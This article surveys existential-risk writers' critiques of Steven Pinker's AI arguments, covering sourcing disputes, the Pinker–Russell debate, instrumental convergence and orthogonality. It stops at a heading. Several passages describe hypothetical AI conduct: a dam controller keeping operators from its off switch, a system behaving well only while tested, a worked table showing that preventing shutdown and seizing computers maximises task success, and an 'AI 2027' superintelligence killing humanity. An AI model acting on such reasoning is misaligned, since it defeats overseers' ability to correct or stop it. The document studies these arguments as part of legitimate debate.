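# Critiques of Steven Pinker's AI risk arguments by existential risk writers

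## Pinker's case against AI doom and the argument his critics defend

Steven Pinker is an experimental psychologist at Harvard University who has written a dozen books. The early ones are mostly about language and the mind, and several of the later ones are about human progress. Since 2018 he has been one of the best-known sceptics of the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) might wipe out humanity. Writers on existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects) have been answering him since then. The dispute began over one chapter of a book and turned into an exchange of open letters in the autumn of 2026.

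In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker documents long-run improvements in health, wealth, safety and peace. The chapter "Existential Threats" addresses the worry that a catastrophe could end this progress. He makes the same case in an essay for *The Globe and Mail* adapted from the book. He discusses AI at greater length in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his chapter in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*. He then updated his case in two pieces for the online magazine Quillette: *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (26 September 2026), addressed to the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and the much longer *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (23 November 2026).

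### Pinker's arguments

Pinker distinguishes two fears about AI. One is that machines will try to dominate people, as they do in films. The other is that a machine will pursue a goal people gave it so single-mindedly that it destroys everything else they care about.

Pinker thinks the fear of domination rests on a bad analogy. Humans have domesticated or exterminated less clever animals, and technologically advanced societies have done much the same to less advanced ones, so a machine cleverer than humans would presumably do the same to us. He argues that this confuses intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal", so the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. Human goals came from natural selection, which is a competition, so human reasoning comes with a desire to beat rivals and accumulate resources. A machine designed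 by engineers did not evolve that way. He knows of no law of complex systems that would turn an intelligent agent into a megalomaniac.

He also doubts that intelligence is something a machine could have in unlimited amounts. "Superintelligence" usually means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Pinker calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", a set of modules that each hold knowledge about how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. People can find food, charm mates and bring up children, while computers can simulate the climate or sort millions of accounting records. He thinks it makes little sense to ask when AI will pass "human level" because he sees no single scale on which it could do so.

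Much of Pinker's argument concerns knowledge. He likens the imagined superintelligence to Laplace's demon, a mythical being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and calculates the whole future from them. He argues that a real system has to learn about the world one domain at a time, by proposing explanations and testing them, and that a faster chip can't speed up tests that depend on physical events, such as a crop ripening. In his view, reading the entire internet would not be enough either, because it is a finite body of data. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes him restating the argument in September 2026, again insisting that a mechanism good at some problems will be bad at others and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

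Pinker argues that even a machine that wanted power would need human help to get it. People would have to build its faster processors, run its power supply and give it robotic limbs, and without their cooperation, he writes, it would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". According to Robbins (2026), Pinker repeats the point in his November 2026 essay, treating AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity as insurance against apocalypse. Robbins's piece, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, is a satire in which Rand grades essays by Alexander and Pinker.

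Pinker calls the fear of accidents self-refuting. The scenarios behind it are versions of King Midas or the genie in the lamp. An AI told to hold the water level behind a dam floods a town, one told to make paper clips turns all the matter it can reach into paper clips, including human bodies, and one told to maximise happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Pinker argues that such scenarios need engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful system but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also need a system that can transmute elements and rewire brains but cannot work out what a plain instruction means. This objection rests on his view that balancing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker intends in context are part of what intelligence is, so an engineer could not build a highly intelligent machine and forget to include them.

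Pinker also thinks that doom scenarios leave out the societies in which engineers work. Rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed rules and designs. Pinker expects AI to be made safe in a similar way, with developers building it in increments, testing it before use and constantly adjusting it afterwards. He believes more broadly that norms and institutions determine how a technology affects people. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warned a class of graduate students, including Pinker, to stay away from speech recognition because he thought its only conceivable use was government surveillance. Pinker observes that rich democracies have long been able to put a camera in every bar and bedroom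 but have not done so.

Pinker's remaining arguments are about predictions of disaster in general. His favourite precedent is the Y2K bug. In the 1990s computer scientists warned that old programs, which stored a year as two digits, would read 2000 as 1900 and crash, and that banks, aircraft and nuclear plants might fail with them. The world spent about a hundred billion dollars on reprogramming. Almost nothing happened, and Pinker stresses that many countries and small businesses that had made no preparations had no trouble either. He grants that one false alarm does not make every alarm false, but he puts annihilation by AI in the same class as Y2K. He also thinks false alarms do harm. He says fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. He adds that people have limited money, brainpower and capacity for worry, and that exotic scenarios divert some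 of these from climate change and nuclear war, which he regards as real and unsolved problems.

Pinker argues that the greatest harm is fatalism, since people who think the world is finished may see no reason to give up fossil fuels. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that with the future so grim they should concentrate on themselves and their loved ones.

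Pinker is skeptical of the probabilities that people attach to extinction. Nobody can rerun history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so a figure of one in a hundred or one in ten thousand reflects little more than its author's confidence. Robbins quotes the phrase "moods with decimal points" from the November essay. In an email exchange with the commentator Richard Hanania, which Hanania published as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Pinker criticized the reasoning behind the figures. A passage that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in March 2023, in *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, describes people who start from a couple of assumptions and add one dubious hypothetical after another, compounding their ignorance each time. Pinker gives no numbers, but as an example, five independent assumptions that each have a 70 per cent chance of being true have about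 a 17 per cent chance of all being true.

Pinker accepts that AI has real dangers. According to the subtitle of his September 2026 letter, the dangers are real but "doomerism" may be counterproductive ("doomer" is his label for people who think AI may well cause extinction). The subtitle of the November piece distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. Robbins's fictional Rand complains that Pinker and Alexander barely disagree about policy, since both consider the technology dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. In *The Globe and Mail*, Pinker wrote that no one can promise a cataclysm will never happen. He rejects the inference from dangers that engineers, courts and regulators can work on to human extinction.

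### The alignment argument

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Pinker's critics defend the argument that a very capable AI with slightly wrong goals could be catastrophic even without malice. This alignment argument has four steps.

1. AI systems may come to exceed people at nearly all intellectual tasks, including planning and persuasion, and people will set them to work as agents that pursue goals in the world.
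2. A high level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. This is the orthogonality thesis. If it is true, making a system smarter does nothing by itself to make its goals better.
3. Nobody has a reliable way to give a system exactly the goal they have in mind. Developers train it by rewarding behaviour they like, and a system that behaves well in training may have acquired a goal that only overlaps with the intended one.
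4. Many different final goals give an agent reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. This is instrumental convergence. A system with a slightly wrong goal therefore has a reason to resist correction, and a capable enough system may succeed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the two theses in 2012. Pinker's own example of a dam shows how they fit together. The operator wants a steady water level and also wants the town below to stay dry, but doesn't think to mention the town. Suppose training rewarded the control system only for keeping the water level steady. A very capable system would know that the operator cares about the town, but by step 2, neither that knowledge nor extra intelligence would make the system care about it too. The system could also work out that an operator who sees a flood coming will shut it down, and that it can't hold the water level once it is off.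 So it has a reason to keep the operator away from the switch, even though it doesn't hate anyone or want to rule.

Pinker and his critics agree more here than their tone suggests. When Pinker writes that being smart is not the same as wanting something, he comes close to stating the orthogonality thesis. He infers that a designed machine need not want power, while his critics infer that it need not want anything good and add that power is useful to an agent whatever it wants.

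Pinker and his critics also disagree about the flooded town. Pinker takes it as a story about a machine that misunderstands its orders, whereas the critics have in mind a machine that understands the orders but acts on a different goal. Pinker trusts engineers to catch a faulty system in testing, before they hand it anything important. The critics reply that a system able to recognise a test has a reason to behave well until the test is over. If Pinker is right that intelligence is a contraption of gadgets, the critics' argument may fail at step 1, before it reaches the question of goals.

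People who accept the argument differ widely on how likely the bad outcome is. Freitas-Groff (2018) defended a modest version in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* In this version, the probability is small and AI's promise is large, but a reasonable person would still want some resources to go to the problem. Alexander's published estimates of the chance that AI will extinguish humanity range from one in five to one in three, and Pinker quotes them with some disbelief.

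### The critics and the occasions

Of the main critics, only Phil Torres (who now publishes as Émile P. Torres) was writing on existential risk as a main subject when the dispute began. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, comes close, having written a good deal about the hazards of emerging technology. Scott Aaronson, the theoretical computer scientist who wrote *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, is a sympathetic outsider. He answered Pinker's questions about information and entropy while Pinker was writing the book, and Pinker thanks him in the preface. Alexander is harder to classify because he blogs about many subjects but also co-wrote "AI 2027", an April 2025 forecast. In one of its endings, a superintelligence waits until its alignment looks solved and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

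People often discuss existential risk on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement. Many commenters there like Pinker. One reader of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site, was a "huge fan" but was sad to see him argue for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* considered him "(mostly) on our side".

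The 2026 exchange took place while AI risk was in the news. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public note warning that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Duncan (2026) supposes in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* that most newcomers first encountered the idea through this note. Later that month Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him on X to a public debate. He accused Pinker of making or boosting personal attacks on people who fear AI, such as claims that they are paranoid or that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy.

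Pinker declined, replying that formal debates with an audience vote reward zingers and turn a complicated question into a choice between two sides. He apologised for any inadvertent offence, denied having attacked Alexander personally, and stood by his view that most doomer scenarios are preposterous. He also set out four arguments. Alexander answered them in October, then turned to Pinker's public writing on the subject, which he considered dishonourable. Pinker's November essay responds to that charge.

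The main occasions, in order:

- **2018:** Torres publishes *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, which accuses Pinker of misquoting sources, among other faults. Aaronson reviews the book warmly, and a further reply, *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, appears on the EA Forum.
- **January 2019:** Torres renews the attack in the magazine Salon. Pinker responds through the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog, in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*.
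- **2019:** Häggström criticises Pinker's treatment of AI risk.
- **June 2022:** Aaronson publishes his debate with Pinker on AI scaling, which grew out of emails about the language model GPT-3 that also involved Alexander and the psychologist Gary Marcus. The two resume in July, as *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) records.
- **20 September 2026:** Alexander issues his challenge.
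- **26 September 2026:** Pinker declines it in Quillette.
- **6 October 2026:** Alexander publishes his open letter.
- **23 November 2026:** Pinker replies at length. Four days later he takes the case to Michael Shermer's podcast, in an episode that Shermer (2026) titled *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*.

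## Torres's charge that Pinker misuses his sources, and Pinker's reply

Torres admired Pinker's earlier book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* and had often cited it. When *Enlightenment Now* came out, they went through the chapter "Existential Threats", quoting and commenting on one passage at a time. The critique ran to 35 pages and covered only the opening part of the chapter. Torres announced it on LessWrong as a series of three posts, but their account there, philosophytorres, shows only two, from 12 and 13 May 2018. On 26 January 2019 the magazine Salon ran a shorter and angrier version, *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment* (Torres, 2019). Pinker replied in an email to Jerry Coyne, who posted it three days later as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*.

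Torres wrote all this as a member of the existential risk community, and had defended the worry about AI against Michael Shermer in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (October 2017). Torres has since turned against the community. According to Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Torres used to be a longtermist (someone who thinks that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now) but became convinced that longtermism was deeply harmful. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru now attack a group of ideas they call TESCREAL, which includes longtermism and effective altruism. By 2021 Torres, posting on the EA Forum as philosophytorres, was accusing effective altruists of "authoritarian" behaviour towards critics. This change of view doesn't affect the checking of quotations, but it does undercut one of Torres's arguments about fatalism.

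### The two quotations

In a passage on psychics, televangelists, men with sandwich boards and myths such as Pandora's box, Pinker quotes "the engineer Eric Zencey" on the "seduction in apocalyptic thinking", which gives people who believe they live in the Last Days a sense that their lives matter to history. Pinker took the line from an article by Ronald Bailey in the libertarian magazine Reason, and Bailey gave no source. Torres traced it to a 1988 essay called "Apocalypse and Ecology" and wrote to Zencey, who turned out to be a political economist. Zencey called the quotation "accurate but taken completely out of context". The essay was partly about his own former hope that industrial society would give way to something more decentralised and sustainable. He disliked people using the line to suggest that he saw no ecological apocalypse coming.

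Pinker replied that he had corresponded with Zencey for years. Zencey had told him that he did caution against the narcissistic appeal of apocalyptic thinking, but had added "that doesn't make it wrong". Pinker agreed, and said he had quoted Zencey only about that appeal.

Torres says the line Pinker borrowed from Zencey ended up meaning the opposite of what Zencey intended. That goes too far, since Zencey did find apocalyptic thinking seductive. But Pinker could have briefly mentioned that Zencey also thought the danger was real, which readers would never guess from seeing him grouped with televangelists.

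Kai Bird has a better complaint. Pinker writes that the greatest danger of doom talk is that people will conclude, as a New York Times article put it, that "humanity is screwed". The article was Bird's review of *Almighty*, Dan Zak's book about nuclear weapons. The grim facts Bird cited were that nine countries held about 16,000 warheads and that three or four men could smuggle a bomb into New York. He told Torres he thought someone would more likely than not use a nuclear weapon, but that he "didn't mean to say Armageddon is inevitable".

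Pinker called this a misreading of an irreverent transition. He said he had borrowed some pithy words to introduce the subject of fatalism and never claimed that Bird agreed with him. But Pinker uses the quotation as an example of the despair he fears, not just to introduce the subject, and Bird wasn't despairing. Bird was also writing about nuclear war, which Pinker himself counts among the "unmistakable" threats, so the example can't show that speculative dangers such as AI drive people to give up.

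Torres also objected to a footnote that cites a book by David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce for Pinker's suggestion that people might survive a future disaster by growing food under lights powered by nuclear fusion. Denkenberger told Torres that he and Pearce had never mentioned fusion and had considered only existing technology, with which growing food under lights would be too expensive. Pinker replied that his scenario was deliberately far-fetched and that the footnote only credited the pair with the idea. The complaint is minor, because Pinker's argument about AI does not depend on the fusion-powered lights, or on Zencey or Bird.

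### Stuart Russell and the list of sceptics

Pinker lists Stuart Russell among "AI experts who are publicly skeptical" that advanced AI threatens an existential catastrophe. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the best-known AI textbook, told Torres by email that this was "an incorrect characterization".

The public record supports Russell. Brookings's *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that in 2014 Russell joined the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark in warning of AI systems that could out-invent human researchers and develop weapons people can't understand. Fifteen months before Pinker's book appeared, Dafoe and Russell (2016) published *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that a system need not be malevolent to be dangerous, only more intelligent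 than the people who set its objectives.

In his reply Pinker granted that Russell worries about "poorly designed" AI, but pointed out that Russell had also written of "reasons for optimism" and listed five ways in which people would manage the risks. Pinker took these as reasons to think the fears ill-conceived in the first place. He accused Russell of a "two-step" in which one imagines an outlandish technology with no safeguards and then announces that it needs safeguards. This argues that Russell ought to be a sceptic without showing that he was one, and Pinker's email contains no correction.

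Russell has not come to agree with Pinker since. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he and Pinker debated whether superintelligent AI threatens humanity. In 2023 Russell signed the Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* includes him among the experts who are still worried.

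Pinker used the list, along with a survey, to support his claim that most AI researchers dismiss the threat. Russell's view alone can't settle what most researchers believe, and the survey doesn't depend on him. But a list of experts is persuasive because of who is on it, and Pinker had put Russell, one of the most eminent, on the wrong side. Of the citation errors Torres found, this one most weakens what Pinker says about AI, though it affects only his evidence about expert opinion, not his argument that intelligence doesn't bring a will to power.

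Torres's own use of experts has a weakness too. Torres disputes Pinker's view that these events are highly improbable by citing an informal survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19 per cent. But people who choose to study extinction probably think it more likely than others do, just as people who build AI may be inclined to think it safe.

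### A straw man, a missing fact and the Y2K bug

Torres cites Pinker's word for the AI scenario, "Robopocalypse", as a straw man. Torres objects that no serious expert expects a robot uprising, and that the worry is about keeping control of algorithms smarter than people. The label is unfair mockery, but Pinker also responds to the fear of accidents. Torres therefore has to show that he misrepresents that fear too, and checking his footnotes won't settle whether he does.

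Pinker made a plainer mistake about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can. Torres quotes Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, who had used Pinker as an example of misinformation about superintelligence. Pinker had said that as far as he knew there were "no projects to build an AGI", because it would be commercially dubious and the concept was barely coherent. There were at least 45, including one at Harvard, his own university. In Quillette's interview *Steven Pinker* (2018), he said more carefully that general AI did not yet exist and was "probably an incoherent concept". A philosopher could defend that, but the claim about projects was false. The error mattered to his conclusion, because people have less reason to worry about a machine that nobody is trying to build. Pinker does not address it in his email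 to Coyne.

Pinker's account of the Y2K bug is the best case for the charge of cherry-picking. His source was a New York Times article of about 400 words with an accompanying video. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* compares what he took from them with what he left out. According to the article, the whole thing was not a goof, since much of the alarm was overblown but there were also "legitimate concerns". The video's narrator reports the US Senate's finding that government and industry had averted a crisis, though they had perhaps spent 30 per cent too much. The work also helped financial markets reopen quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Pinker mentions none of this and concludes that the threat was barely more serious than a sidewalk prophet's sign.

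So the charge of selective reading holds, but Pinker's example keeps some force. He had one good piece of evidence that the repairs were often unnecessary, which is that some countries and small businesses got by without them, and Torres doesn't address it. Still, Pinker can't treat Y2K as a settled case of delusion. It may have been a real problem that people spent too much to fix, and someone who worries about AI would be delighted with a similar outcome.

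Another footnote bears more directly on AI risk. Pinker says that estimates of the chance of catastrophe tend to run too high because people overrate dangers that come easily to mind and give bad news too much weight. He cites six pages of *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. Torres looked them up and found a discussion of how the size of terrorist attacks varies, with no mention of either bias. Both biases are well known to psychologists, and Pinker may be right that they inflate such estimates. But this claim is one of his reasons for discounting the figures that worried experts give, so he needed a source that supported it.

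### Do warnings make people give up?

Pinker offers weak evidence for his claim that warnings of doom do harm. In the 2013 survey he cites, most of the people who expected their way of life to end wanted to look after their own, but he gives no figure for everyone else. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell whether the pessimists were any more likely to want this, and even a large difference wouldn't show that warnings had caused it. The question was also about a way of life, which might end for reasons unrelated to extinction or AI.

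Torres finds similar problems in Pinker's other evidence. Pinker quotes an environmental communicator who says that a quarter of Australian children expect the world to end before they grow up. Torres traced the figure through a website and a paper to the original report, which also found that 44 per cent of children were worried about the future impact of climate change. Torres found that rather encouraging, since fear can motivate people as well as paralyse them. Pinker also borrows the journalist Gregg Easterbrook's idea that "collapse anxiety" keeps Americans from enjoying their prosperity. Torres looked for supporting data in Easterbrook's book and found only assertion.

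Torres answers that people in the field offer hope that the future could be wonderful if humanity avoids catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord and others write of "existential hope", and Bostrom wrote that the point was not to "wallow in gloom and doom". Torres endorses the economist Paul Romer's "conditional optimism", which Pinker cites in *Enlightenment Now*. Torres adds that fear for the future led them into the work. Pinker offers a contrasting anecdote from a teacher who had fallen into depression over the daily headlines and slept better after reading the book.

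However, hope among researchers is a poor guide to what the public hears. A researcher may have conditional hope while people who read about the research remember only the catastrophe. Torres partly recognizes this when they complain that Pinker never makes clear whether he means warnings to specialists or to everyone. Much of the researchers' hope also came from the prospect of trillions of worthwhile lives spread across the universe, which Torres called a reason for hope at the time but has since attacked as "radical utopianism". Pinker never found that prospect appealing. He replied that Torres was "already writing from a different planet" and that his own hopes were for things like eradicating diseases and reducing autocracy.

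Freitas-Groff considered the harms Pinker warned of one at a time and was fairer to him than Torres was. He thought the nuclear arms race and the invasion of Iraq were badly chosen examples of false alarms that led to disaster. Pinker wants people to talk about nuclear weapons despite that history, so he must think there is a safe way to do it, and the same could be true of AI. The complaint that AI risk uses up scarce resources begs the question, because whether the money is wasted depends on whether the risk is serious. Freitas-Groff partly conceded the psychological harm, since he had seen a few effective altruists neglect ordinary decencies, such as not harming animals, for the sake of the long term.

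His main defence was that AI safety researchers had become careful about hyperbole. When he suggested in 2017 that they should publicise the risk more, they objected strongly. This was a good answer to Pinker in 2018, but it is weaker now that Jacob Coxon has left Anthropic with a public note in September 2026.

None of this could show that the danger isn't real. Pinker concedes this in the chapter, writing that people's emotions "are irrelevant if the risks are real". If warnings do make people fatalistic, that is a reason to word them carefully or aim them at people who can act on them.

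### Carelessness or dishonesty?

Torres ended the Salon article by inviting readers to look for more errors, "perhaps intentionally concealed". Two days later, Häggström (2019) took the accusation further in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*. He wrote that he had loved Pinker's books on the mind and used to think him an honest and trustworthy scholar. He thought the errors in the chapter all supported the same conclusion, that existential risk research is silly. He disclosed that Torres had been a guest on a research programme he co-organised and had written a paper with him.

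Häggström's best evidence comes from a panel he and Pinker sat on in Brussels in October 2017, rather than from quotations. Häggström explained the difference between an AI's final goals and the instrumental goals it would adopt to reach them. He says that minutes later Pinker made an error the explanation was meant to prevent. If so, Pinker either wasn't listening or wasn't convinced, and he can't say nobody had told him. But this doesn't show that he was lying, because people can reject an argument and keep repeating their earlier view, often without explaining why.

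Pinker also questioned Torres's motives. His email to Coyne opens by suggesting that Torres was trying to make a career out of warning about AI, and that *Enlightenment Now* therefore "poses an existential threat to Phil Torres's career". Earlier that month, in *Enlightenment Wars*, his essay on the book's critics, Pinker had praised Scott Alexander's distinction between people who treat disputes as mistakes to correct and people who treat them as battles between interests, and had put himself firmly in the first group.

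Pinker wrote the essay before the Salon article appeared, and he doesn't answer Torres by name in it, although its appendix lists the two LessWrong posts. He says at the start that he will resist the temptation to "relitigate" cases he made in the book. To the general charge of cherry-picking, he replies that his graphs use whole datasets on subjects such as lifespan and deaths in war, from the first year available to the last. This is a good defence of the graphs, which Torres hadn't attacked, but it doesn't address what Pinker left out about Y2K. On AI, he calls the general intelligence that will displace humans "a sci-fi fantasy" and refers readers to like-minded articles, including one by the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

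The only correction Pinker reports making for Torres is to the spelling of "Center" in the name of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which he fixed in a later printing. In his email, Pinker doesn't mention Zencey's profession, the second-hand citation, Y2K, or Torres's complaint that Pinker hardly cited any scholars of existential risk and seemed to have consulted none of them about the manuscript. Pinker did cite a popular article on superintelligence that Torres had written for Salon, but Torres thought it had no place in such a book.

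Some readers who shared Torres's worries objected to how Torres presented them. A commenter on Häggström's blog, writing in Swedish, feared that the Salon article had backfired because readers saw Torres as a nitpicker and sided more firmly with Pinker. On the EA Forum, in the comments on *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*, one reader called Pinker's chapter "an extremely bad interlude in an otherwise excellent book" but found the longer critique sprawling and wanted something short and temperate that Pinker might listen to, starting with the mistake about Russell. Another praised Torres for tracking down the original sources but thought the essay lacked the charity and warmth needed to persuade the public. This reader guessed that editing for a broad audience might have removed nuance from Pinker's text.

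Someone else in the thread asked why these readers trusted the other chapters if the one they knew most about was so bad. The first reader answered that they also knew the literature on climate change, population, resource depletion and living standards, and that Pinker was right or nearly right on those subjects.

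## Whether Pinker misstates the alignment argument

The most common complaint about Pinker's treatment of AI is that he has spent years arguing against a claim his critics don't make. Pinker argues that a clever machine need not want to dominate anyone. His critics agree, but they worry that it will gather resources and avoid shutdown because doing so helps it reach some other goal.

Elon Musk made a crude version of the complaint in February 2018, after Pinker dismissed his warnings about AI on a Wired podcast. Morris (2018) reported in Fortune that Musk tweeted that even Pinker didn't understand the difference between narrow AI, such as the software in a car, and general AI with an "open-ended utility function". He presumably meant a measure of success with no level that counts as enough.

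Forum readers were more precise. In his 2022 debate with Aaronson, Pinker mocked people for "imagining that an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". A reader in a discussion carried by both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum quoted the line and thought Pinker "really hasn't understood the argument the other side is making". Another asked whether instrumental convergence was a core idea in AI or only in LessWrong's version of it. In the exchange with Hanania, Pinker wrote that only a "hypothetical clueless engineer" would find it natural to build an AI with the goal of maximising its power. A reader replied that power is a natural "intermediary step to doing pretty much anything else", and borrowed an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In it, a machine told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, seizes all the computers it can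 to hunt for counterexamples.

But Pinker had set out the argument himself by then, in June 2020, on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020), where he and Russell debated the danger. The argument is that a system told to achieve X can't do so if it doesn't exist, so it must protect itself at all costs. Pinker called this fallacious and gave two counterexamples. His iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it in a toilet or letting its battery run down. A bee dies when it stings, because evolution programmed it to protect the colony and not itself. He also accepted the orthogonality thesis, calling it a "fancy-schmancy" name for David Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence.

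Neither counterexample weakens the critics' argument much. An iPhone doesn't make plans, so it can't work out that a dead battery would stop it from carrying them out. The critics need only claim that an agent will protect itself for as long as survival is useful to it, and the bee fits that claim rather well, since it gives up its life when that serves its goal. Pinker refuted the stronger claim that every intelligent system must put its own survival first. The fair form of the charge is therefore that he knows the argument but answers an exaggerated version of it, and that he afterwards went back to arguing about a lust for domination.

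Pinker opens his November 2026 essay with a passage from "AI 2027" that gives the critics' version of the argument. In it, a superintelligence has been covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and it kills people because it finds them "too much of an impediment". Nobody in the story gave it a desire to rule. Shermer nonetheless introduced his interview with Pinker four days later by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power, though that wording is Shermer's.

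### An illustration with numbers

An invented example illustrates the critics' reasoning. An AI system has to finish a hard research task. It has a 0.6 chance of succeeding on its present computers and a 0.9 chance with more computers. There is also a 0.2 chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes, unless it prevents this.

| What the system does | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
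| Leaves everything as it is | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
| Prevents the shutdown | 0.6 |
| Gets more computers | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Does both | 0.9 |

A system that picks whichever plan is most likely to finish the task will do both, since 0.9 is nearly twice 0.48, even though nobody gave it a wish for power or a fear of death. The result would be the same for any task with these probabilities, whether curing a disease or designing a better paper clip.

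However, the example also assumes that the system has only one goal and that both extra actions carry no penalty and are certain to work. Suppose instead that finishing the task is worth 1 to the system and that breaking its operators' rules subtracts 0.5. Taking both actions is then worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, less than the 0.48 from leaving everything as it is, so the system takes neither. Any penalty above 0.42 has the same effect.

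Or suppose that the attempt to do both may fail, in which case the operators switch the system off. The attempt is then worth making only if it works more than about 53 per cent of the time, because 0.48 ÷ 0.9 is about 0.53. A weak system would have good reason to behave, but the same system might stop behaving once it became more capable, without any change in its goal.

### Whether anyone would build such a system

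Pinker's best reply is that nobody has to build a machine with a single goal. He told Russell that even the stupid artefacts people live with aren't designed that way. A car's designers want it to get from A to B quickly, but they also give it brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He agreed that a "super-optimizer" with one goal would be a menace, but thought it would be "self-evidently unintelligent" and that no one would put it in charge of anything. In September 2026 Pinker still put the paperclip maximiser first in his list of preposterous scenarios.

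Russell called the difference between one goal and many "a complete red herring". Engineers have long known how to combine goals, and Uber's software for getting a passenger to the airport already weighs several. Whatever goals a designer puts in, they add up to a ranking of possible futures, and the system pursues the highest-ranked ones. The problem is what the designer leaves out. Russell pointed out that nobody listing human values would think to include the colour of the sky, yet people would be very upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. A powerful optimiser will tend to push such omitted things to extremes if that helps it even slightly with the things on the list.

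In the invented example, if the designers penalize interfering with the off switch but forget to penalize taking the computers, the system will leave the switch alone and take the computers, because 0.72 is still higher than 0.48.

Russell accused Pinker of attacking a series of straw men. Pinker answered that he had been careful to avoid them, and that he had taken one of the silliest scenarios, in which an AI gives people tumours to study cancer, from Russell's own book. Pinker has a point, since writers on AI risk chose these examples and a reader who finds them absurd isn't misquoting anyone. In defence, Russell said that Bostrom never thought paper clips were a likely way for humanity to end and used them only to show how an innocent-looking goal can go wrong. Pinker's mockery of the examples doesn't refute that point.

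Russell also had a real case. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had told him that one would have to be extremely stupid to give a powerful system the wrong objective and deploy it worldwide. Russell asked about the algorithms that chose what people saw to maximize clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped using clicks years before and, when Russell asked why, said that clicks were the incorrect objective. So clever engineers had done roughly what Pinker thought only idiots would do, although they had also noticed and changed it, as Pinker expects engineers to do.

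Russell's claim about rankings proves less than he suggests, though. One can describe any agent with consistent preferences, even a contented person who wants a quiet life, as pursuing the futures it ranks highest. Its preferences still need not be simple or extreme. A commenter on the Hanania exchange made much the same objection, adding that people rarely pursue the simple goals they profess and that a trained AI need not pursue the measure its developers used to train it.

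That last remark also weakens Pinker's argument. Russell was mostly describing machines whose designers write down an objective. Today's language models get their goals from training, so it is not very reassuring that no sane engineer would write down a single goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff are among the most pessimistic writers on AI, bases its case on this problem. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals and that those goals would very likely be wrong. They expect human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods.

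Pinker's side has a better objection than the bee to the further claim that wrong goals would lead an AI to seize power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong form of instrumental convergence and that none of the leading defences establishes one strong enough. The gap is wide in the invented example, which gives the system a reason to acquire more computers but no reason to acquire all of them, let alone to disempower humanity.

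Arepo (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, a self-described work in progress by a non-expert. Arepo argues that people have defined instrumental convergence too vaguely for it to predict much, and that on the best reading it is a poor guide to how AI systems behave. Anyone who finds these objections persuasive can reject the alignment argument without accusing its proponents of projecting male psychology onto machines.

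### Knowing what people mean

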